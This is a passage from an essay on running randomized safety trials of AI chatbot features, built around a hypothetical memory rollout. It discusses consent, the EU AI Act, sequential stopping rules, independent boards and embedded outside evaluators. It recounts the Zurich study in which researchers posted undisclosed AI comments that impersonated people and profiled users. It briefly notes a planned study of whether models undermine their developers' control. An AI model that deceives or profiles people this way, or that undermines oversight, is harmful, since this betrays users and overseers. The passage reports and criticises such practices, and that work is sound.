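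In *Research at Facebook* (2014), Mike Schroepfer, the company's chief technology officer, announced an internal review panel, training for staff and closer scrutiny of research on personal subjects such as emotions. He also wrote that the company should have considered methods other than an experiment. Using another method might have avoided the outcry, but it would have lacked the randomized comparison that made the result credible.

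The Petrie-Flom Center (2014), a research centre at Harvard Law School, published a commentary asking whether Facebook's reviewers had any training in research ethics and whether its scientists could appeal. Review boards mistakenly approve some bad studies and block some good ones. Bit by Bit notes that some people argue companies continued such experiments and merely stopped talking about them, which would be a worse consequence.

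### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Over about four months from late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They wanted to know how persuasive AI could be among people who didn't know they were talking to it. Their accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them, which broke the forum's rules.

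Some accounts falsely claimed to belong to particular people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used another AI model to guess personal details of the person being answered, such as age, gender and political views, from that person's past posts. The researchers told the forum's moderators only afterward, and the moderators told users in April 2025. Many users were angry that strangers had deceived and profiled them in a place they had come to for honest argument.

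The researchers defended the study as a way to learn about a danger that malicious groups could already exploit. That is a serious argument, but it doesn't explain why they could not have recruited volunteers and told them that some commenters might be AI. The moderators filed a complaint, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The researchers decided not to publish their results, so the findings for which they had deceived people never received a proper review.

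A company's rollout would usually resemble the Facebook study more than the Zurich one, since the company would be changing its own product rather than impersonating people on someone else's. The Zurich case still shows the risk of relying on ethics review. A university committee reviewed the project beforehand and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. A company ethics panel would have the same weakness if managers could overrule it.

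### What the rules require

The Ottawa Statement, which is guidance rather than law, recommends that an ethics committee review every cluster trial with human participants. Under the statement, the committee may waive consent only if the research isn't feasible otherwise and poses no more than minimal risk, meaning about the level of risk in daily life. The statement also rejects the idea that randomizing clinics instead of patients removes the need for consent.

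The Common Rule, the main US set of rules on research ethics, has similar conditions for a waiver of informed consent. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, researchers must be unable to practicably carry it out without the waiver, and the waiver must not harm people's rights or welfare. If researchers want to use identifiable information, they must show that they can't practicably do the study without it. Where appropriate, they should tell people about the study afterward.

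Many safety rollouts would not easily meet these conditions. A company that runs a trial because it fears an increase in severe distress can hardly describe the risk as minimal. It could argue that users would face the same risk after an ordinary launch, but this again holds only if the launch is certain. It also can't easily claim that asking for consent is impractical when it can show a message to a million users in a day. A waiver is more plausible for a trial that compares two reasonable designs for a crisis helpline message.

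The Common Rule mostly covers research that US federal agencies conduct or fund. Verma acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow it. A company that works with a university may have to follow the university's policies, and one that tests a medical device may fall under separate Food and Drug Administration rules. An AI company that tests its own chatbot on its own users with its own money can often avoid both.

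Article 60 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for tests on real people, but it covers only certain high-risk systems before they go on the market, including systems for hiring, credit scoring and emergency dispatch. The company needs an authority's approval for its testing plan and must normally finish within six months, which can be extended once by another six. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 61 requires participants to give free and informed consent before they take part. The main exception is for law enforcement, under further conditions.

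Under the Act's original timetable, both articles were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, but not the two articles on testing. These articles would not normally cover the memory trial, because a general-purpose chatbot is not on the high-risk list and this one is already on the market. European data protection law would still restrict what the company could do with information about users' health.

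### Consent, notice and opting out

For a trial like the one of chatbot memory, the company should usually ask users for consent before the random draw. It could show them a short screen, separate from its terms of service, explaining that memory might affect their wellbeing, that chance will decide whether they get it now or in six months, and what data the company will collect. Anyone who says no keeps the existing product. Asking before the draw keeps the two groups comparable, because both contain only people who agreed.

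Asking for consent limits the trial to volunteers, who may differ from other users. If only 15% agree, the trial gives a fair comparison among them but may not predict the effect on everyone else. The company could compare volunteers with the whole user base on age and past use to see how unusual they are. Realistic trials can still obtain consent. *Informed Consent in Pragmatic Trials* examined trials published from 2014 to 2019 and found that 85% had obtained consent, while 7% reported a waiver or no consent.

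When the risk is minimal and asking for consent is impractical, the company can still tell users about the trial. *An Intervention to Increase Advance Care Planning Among Older Adults* describes a stepped-wedge trial that used videos and staff training to help cancer patients plan their care. An ethics board waived the requirement for individual consent, but the researchers posted flyers about the trial in the clinics. An AI company could put a banner in its app and publish a page with the trial's dates and purpose. The Ottawa Statement encourages such notices but does not count them as consent.

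Explaining a trial fully to users beforehand can bias its result. For example, users who know that the trial concerns distress may start watching themselves for it. In such cases, the company could tell users that it is comparing two versions and will explain the details later. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests debriefing participants at the end of an experiment if telling them in advance would confound it. Delaying the explanation is reasonable for a change of tone in a chatbot's replies, but not for a feature that the company suspects could put someone in hospital.

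Users should be able to opt out of the memory feature and, separately, of the company's use of their data. Someone who only turns memory off stays in the intention-to-treat analysis, but someone who withdraws their data drops out of it, so the company should report how many people withdrew from each group. If distressed users withdraw mainly from the group with memory, the feature will look safer than it is.

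The company also has to respond during the trial if a questionnaire suggests that someone is in danger. It should offer the same help in both groups, even though this may prevent some of the harm it is trying to measure.

Children need more protection than adults because they are less able to judge the risks. The company could leave them out of the first trial, using a more reliable age check than a self-reported birth date. If it later had good reason to study teenagers, it should get consent from both the teenager and a parent, and begin with a small group. But excluding children protects them only if the company also keeps the feature from them after the trial. If it tests a memory feature on adults and then releases it to everyone, 14-year-olds will get a feature that nobody has tested on people their age.

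## Running a rollout trial inside an AI company

Before a company starts a safety trial, it has to write down what it will measure, who can stop the trial and what result would make it withdraw the product. The protocol below does this for long-term memory in a consumer chatbot. The company, its numbers and its thresholds are hypothetical.

### The protocol

The company invites the chatbot's five million adult users to join a six-month trial of memory, and one million agree. A computer gives each of them a 90% chance of being offered memory now and a 10% chance of waiting six months. People who decline can enter the same draw later, but they can't get memory any other way. If they could, the people keenest on memory would have a reason to stay out of the trial.

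| Part of the protocol | Choice |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The difference in the share of adults with severe distress after six months, between offering them memory and making them wait |
| Unit | One person, even if that person has several accounts |
| Frozen components | What the chatbot stores, how it uses what it stores, the default settings and the questionnaires |
| Primary harm | A score above a fixed threshold on a distress questionnaire |
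| Margin | 2 extra cases per 1,000 people |
| Main analysis | Everyone as assigned, including people who never use memory or who close their accounts |

The company freezes the memory feature during the trial but keeps updating the model. Both groups get every update on the same day, so the trial estimates the effect of adding memory to whatever model is current. The company also keeps participants' conversations out of its training data, so that memory's effects can't spread from one group to the other through model updates.

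A margin of 2 per 1,000 means tolerating up to 1,800 extra cases of severe distress among 900,000 people. Managers who find that number unacceptable should choose a smaller margin and run a larger trial.

Suppose 20 in 1,000 people would be severely distressed without memory. If memory makes no difference, the company needs about 572,000 completed questionnaires for a 90% chance of passing. With two equal groups it would need only about 206,000, but 103,000 of the respondents would have to wait for memory, compared with 57,000 under the 90/10 split. The company expects 60% of participants to answer, so a million should be enough. The 95% confidence interval will extend about 1.2 per 1,000 on either side of the estimate.

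The 400,000 people who don't answer are the weakest part of the plan. If the two groups had equal rates of distress among people who answer, memory would pass unless non-responders with memory had at least 3.2 more cases per 1,000 than those still waiting for it. The company could phone 5,000 non-responders in each group, but that would measure the difference only to within about 5.5 per 1,000. The calls would reveal a large gap but couldn't rule out one of 3.2 per 1,000, so the company would probably do better to spend the money on getting more people to answer in the first place.

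Some people in the waiting group will use a competitor's chatbot that has memory, so each month the company asks both groups whether they use any chatbot with memory. It can declare memory safe only if the share who do is at least 40 percentage points higher in the group offered memory. At 40 points, a difference of 2 per 1,000 between the groups corresponds to 5 per 1,000 among the people whose use changed. If the gap in use is smaller, the company can still report the effect of its own launch, but it has learned too little about memory itself to declare it safe.

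The decision rule depends on the confidence interval:

| 95% confidence interval after six months | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Entirely below 2 per 1,000 | Offers memory to everyone |
| Includes 2 per 1,000 | Turns memory off by default, changes it and tests it again |
| Entirely above 2 per 1,000 | Withdraws memory |

The middle row matters most, because without it managers would be tempted to treat an unclear result as permission to continue. When the company reports a pass, it should also publish the estimated number of extra cases. For example, an estimate of 0.7 per 1,000, with an interval from −0.5 to 1.9, would pass, but the best estimate would still be 630 extra cases among the people offered memory.

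### Looking at the data early

If memory is causing hospital admissions, six months is too long to wait to find out. The monthly questionnaire therefore asks about emergency visits and hospital admissions for mental health, and clinicians who don't know which group the person is in confirm each case. Throughout the trial, somebody has to keep checking whether too many of the confirmed cases are in the memory group.

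Checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many outcomes does. If analysts test at the usual 5% threshold once a month for six months, and each month adds the same amount of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 15.5%. With 20 such tests, it is about 25%.

Sequential boundaries solve this by raising the bar at each look, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial stays at 5%. An ordinary test raises an alarm when the difference reaches 1.96 standard errors. Two well-known sets of boundaries for six looks are:

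| Look | Pocock boundary, in standard errors | O'Brien–Fleming boundary, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 2.45 | 5.03 |
| Month 2 | 2.45 | 3.56 |
| Month 3 | 2.45 | 2.90 |
| Month 4 | 2.45 | 2.51 |
| Month 5 | 2.45 | 2.25 |
| Month 6 | 2.45 | 2.05 |

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires very strong evidence to stop a trial early, but makes the final test only slightly stricter than it would be without interim analyses. This suits claims of benefit, because impressive early results often shrink. It is a poor choice for detecting harm, because the harm would have to be enormous to stop the trial in the first month.

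Both sets assume a planned schedule. Analysts who want to look whenever a new case arrives can use always-valid inference, which controls false alarms however often they look. One version keeps a running score that starts at 1. The memory group is nine times as large as the waiting group, so if memory has no effect, each new crisis has a 9 in 10 chance of being in the memory group. If memory doubles the rate, the chance is 18 in 19. Each crisis multiplies the score by the ratio of its probabilities under the two assumptions:

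crisis in the memory group: (18/19) / (9/10) ≈ 1.053

crisis in the waiting group: (1/19) / (1/10) ≈ 0.526

Suppose that 95 of the first 100 crises occur in the memory group and 5 in the waiting group. The score is then about 5.3. If the same proportions hold after 200 crises, with 190 in the memory group and 10 in the waiting group, the score reaches about 28. If the first 100 crises had instead split 90 to 10, as expected from a harmless feature, the score would have fallen to about 0.16.

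If memory has no effect, the score's average stays at 1, because 0.9 × 1.053 + 0.1 × 0.526 = 1. If the score reached 20 in more than 1 in 20 trials, its average would be higher than 1, so an alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of going off falsely, even if analysts update the score every hour. The calculation assumes that cases are equally likely to be detected in both groups. If people in the waiting group answer fewer questionnaires, analysts have to replace the 9 in 10 with the memory group's share of the people who answered.

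### Who can stop the trial

An independent safety board reviews the results during the trial. The board might include a psychiatrist, a statistician, an experienced trialist and someone who has been through a mental health crisis. Its members see the results for each group, but the company's product managers do not. A manager who saw a good result in the second month would be tempted to end the wait early, and one who saw a bad result might quietly change the feature.

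The company agrees in writing to turn memory off within a day if the board tells it to. The company can also decide to turn memory off itself, but only the board can end the trial early on the grounds that the results look good.

The board pauses the trial when the running score reaches 10, which allows up to a 10% chance of a false alarm. Waiting for a score of 20 would lower that chance but expose users to any harm for longer. Suppose that without memory, 2 in 10,000 people would have a confirmed crisis within six months, and that memory doubles this rate. The score would reach 10 after about 155 crises, in the eleventh week, and 20 after about 202, in the fourteenth. Memory would have caused about 22 of the 47 additional crises.

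A mistaken pause, by comparison, leaves people without a convenience while the board investigates, which is the main reason to accept weaker evidence for stopping than for declaring a benefit. The statistical reason is that extra looks at the data don't weaken the final test of safety if they can only stop the trial for harm, because an unsafe feature gets another chance to pass only from looks that can end the trial with a pass.

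The threshold for pausing the trial shouldn't be too low, though. Memory may help some people, for instance by reminding the chatbot that a user has an eating disorder, and a false alarm would take that protection away. And if the board paused the trial every few weeks, nobody would have six months of continuous use, which is what the trial is meant to study. A sensible intermediate step is to pause new offers while investigating the cases so far.

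Some events are serious enough that the board should stop the trial without waiting for a statistical test. For example, if the chatbot brings up a user's old suicide plan unprompted and the user then acts on it, the board should stop the trial that day.

### Who controls the evidence

A company that runs its own trial controls the random draw, the data and the decision to publish. The experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election show how much outside researchers can gain from working with a company, and what they may still miss. *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (UT News, 2023) describes three experiments with consenting participants. Andrew Guess and 16 other academics worked with researchers from Meta, which owns both platforms. The academics helped decide which data to collect (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

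*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which some users got a feed with the newest posts first instead of the usual algorithmic feed. Those users saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes, including polarization, did not change significantly over three months.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later pointed out that Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The algorithmic feed therefore differed from the usual one for part of the experiment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that untrustworthy sources normally supply 6% of an algorithmic feed and 5% of a chronological one, and that the emergency settings cut the algorithmic feed's share to 3%. In a trial during the emergency, switching to a chronological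 feed would raise the share by 2 percentage points, although in ordinary times it would lower it by 1.

The criticism does not undermine the random assignment, so the estimates are still valid for the feeds people had in those months, but readers could wrongly take them as evidence about Facebook's algorithm in general. Courthouse News reports that the original authors replied in a letter to the journal. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

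A written record would have made that dispute easy to settle. In the memory trial, the company gives outside analysts a log of every change to either group's product, on the day of the change. The outsiders also need control over several other things:

- A university statistician makes the random draw and keeps the list of who is in each group.
- A separate survey team collects the questionnaires, so company staff never handle the answers.
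- The outside analysts run the main analysis and can publish it without the company's approval. The company can remove personal data and security details, but not results.
- The company deposits the money for all this before the trial starts, so it can't cut the budget after bad news.

Some tampering is easy to detect. If each of a million people has a 10% chance of waiting, the waiting group should contain 100,000 people, give or take about 600. If the final data include only 98,000, some people are missing, and the analysts should find out why before comparing the groups.

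A less obvious error is to count a missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) found that Anthropic had done this with one answer in a staff survey used in a risk report. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence inadequate. The same mistake could produce a false result in the memory trial. Suppose 2% of people in both groups are distressed, but only 50% of the memory group answers, compared with 60% of the waiting group. An analyst who counted every missing answer as "not distressed" would find 10 cases per 1,000 people with memory and 12 without, and would wrongly conclude that memory protects people from distress.

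### What outside assessors can see now

Since September 2026, AI companies have started to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in certain categories and decides what belongs in them. Examples include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture, according to Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian report on the agreement. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

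In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is an understandable reason to withhold research methods, but a poor one to hide how many users became severely distressed. If a safety trial ended this way, the public would learn that the memory feature had passed but couldn't check the numbers.

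OpenAI's agreements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce accepts no payment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control.

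None of these arrangements gives outsiders control of experiments on users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", which leaves out live A/B tests. He also argues that the access falls short of what Sam Altman promised in September. Anthropic's arrangement is broad enough that METR might be able to ask about live experiments, but seeing the results would not give METR control over the random assignment or the collection of outcomes. The assessors' expertise is also mostly in how models behave, whereas a trial of severe distress needs people who know how to run clinical studies.

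How to fund embedded evaluators is also unsettled. Anthropic is paying Accenture for its evaluation, but according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support this kind of work. It also acknowledges, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

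### Registering and reporting the trial

Before the draw, the company posts the protocol, the analysis code and a date for publishing the results in a public registry. Without a publication date, unwelcome or sensitive results can stay private indefinitely. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with researchers, and the teams did not expect to publish three of them, for commercial or security reasons.

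Publishing the code helps others find mistakes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research that found serious coding errors in about a quarter of articles, even in fields that require authors to share their data and code.

That paper also describes the existing reporting standards. CONSORT is a widely used checklist for reporting randomized trials, and CONSORT-AI adds 14 items for medical AI, including the version of the algorithm, how the developers update it and how people use its output. SPIRIT-AI is the equivalent for trial protocols. Both standards are designed for medical products that stay the same during the trial, so the memory trial would also need to report its log of model updates and its data on the use of other chatbots. A company that introduced memory region by region could use the separate CONSORT extension for stepped-wedge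 trials.

The 33 guidelines from May 2026 are a closer fit because they were written for trials of AI systems that change quickly. They include fixing the model version, monitoring whether people use the AI as assigned, and stating which people and settings the result applies to. The memory trial would deliberately leave the model version unfixed, since it tests memory with whatever model is current.

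The guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about cause and effect. In a safety trial, this could let a company dismiss evidence of harm. If the memory trial found 1.5 extra cases per 1,000, the p-value would be about 0.01, and a company using the stricter threshold could report no significant harm. It would make more sense to apply that threshold to the company's claim that memory is safe. The interval would then extend 1.7 per 1,000 on either side of the estimate, and memory would pass only if the estimate was below about 0.3 per 1,000.

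### Practical objections

Managers may object that the model will be out of date by the time the results arrive. This is a serious problem for a trial of one model, but it matters less here because the trial tests the memory feature and both groups get each new model. If engineers redesign memory in the fourth month, though, the company has to start again. Slow publication makes the problem worse. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists papers from July 2023 to December 2024, three to four years after the election. The company could publish the memory trial's results within two months because the main analysis is already written when the trial starts.

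Another objection is that competitors won't wait. The 100,000 people waiting for memory are only 2% of users, but another four million declined to join the trial and don't have it either. Still, anyone who wants memory can enter the draw and has a nine in ten chance of getting it immediately. The company mainly loses customers who want memory but dislike the trial, and those who are unlucky in the draw and leave. A large company can probably bear that loss. A start-up with 50,000 users has too few people to run this trial, and would have to pool its users with those of other companies or look for larger effects.

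The objection is also stronger against a trial that delays the whole launch. If a company has good reason to fear severe harm, it should delay even though its competitors won't, and their unwillingness is a reason for a rule that applies to all of them.

Lawyers will raise the hardest objection, that the trial creates evidence against the company. A finding that memory raises severe distress would help anyone who sues over it. Even the protocol could look terrible in court, since it records that the company was prepared to tolerate 1,800 extra cases. One reply is that launching without a trial means tolerating an unknown number, possibly a much larger one. That is a good moral argument, but it may not reassure a lawyer, because without a trial there would be no written figure to use against the company.

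A company can also get into trouble for ignoring warning signs, and a registered trial with an independent board would help show that it took care. But the trial protects the company only if it acts on the result. A company that finds harm and keeps the feature unchanged will be in a worse position than one that never looked for it.

The legal risk therefore remains, and it gives companies a reason to avoid such trials or keep the results secret. For example, a company might have its lawyers commission the analysis and then claim the results are privileged. Anthropic can ask METR to redact privileged material. Under the protocol, the university commissions the analysis to prevent this. Lawmakers could change the incentive more directly by requiring trials for widely used features, or by limiting how plaintiffs can use the results of a registered trial if the company published them promptly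 and fixed the problem. Such a limit would make it harder for injured users to win lawsuits, so it would be hard to justify unless the trials prevented more injuries than the number for which companies escaped liability.
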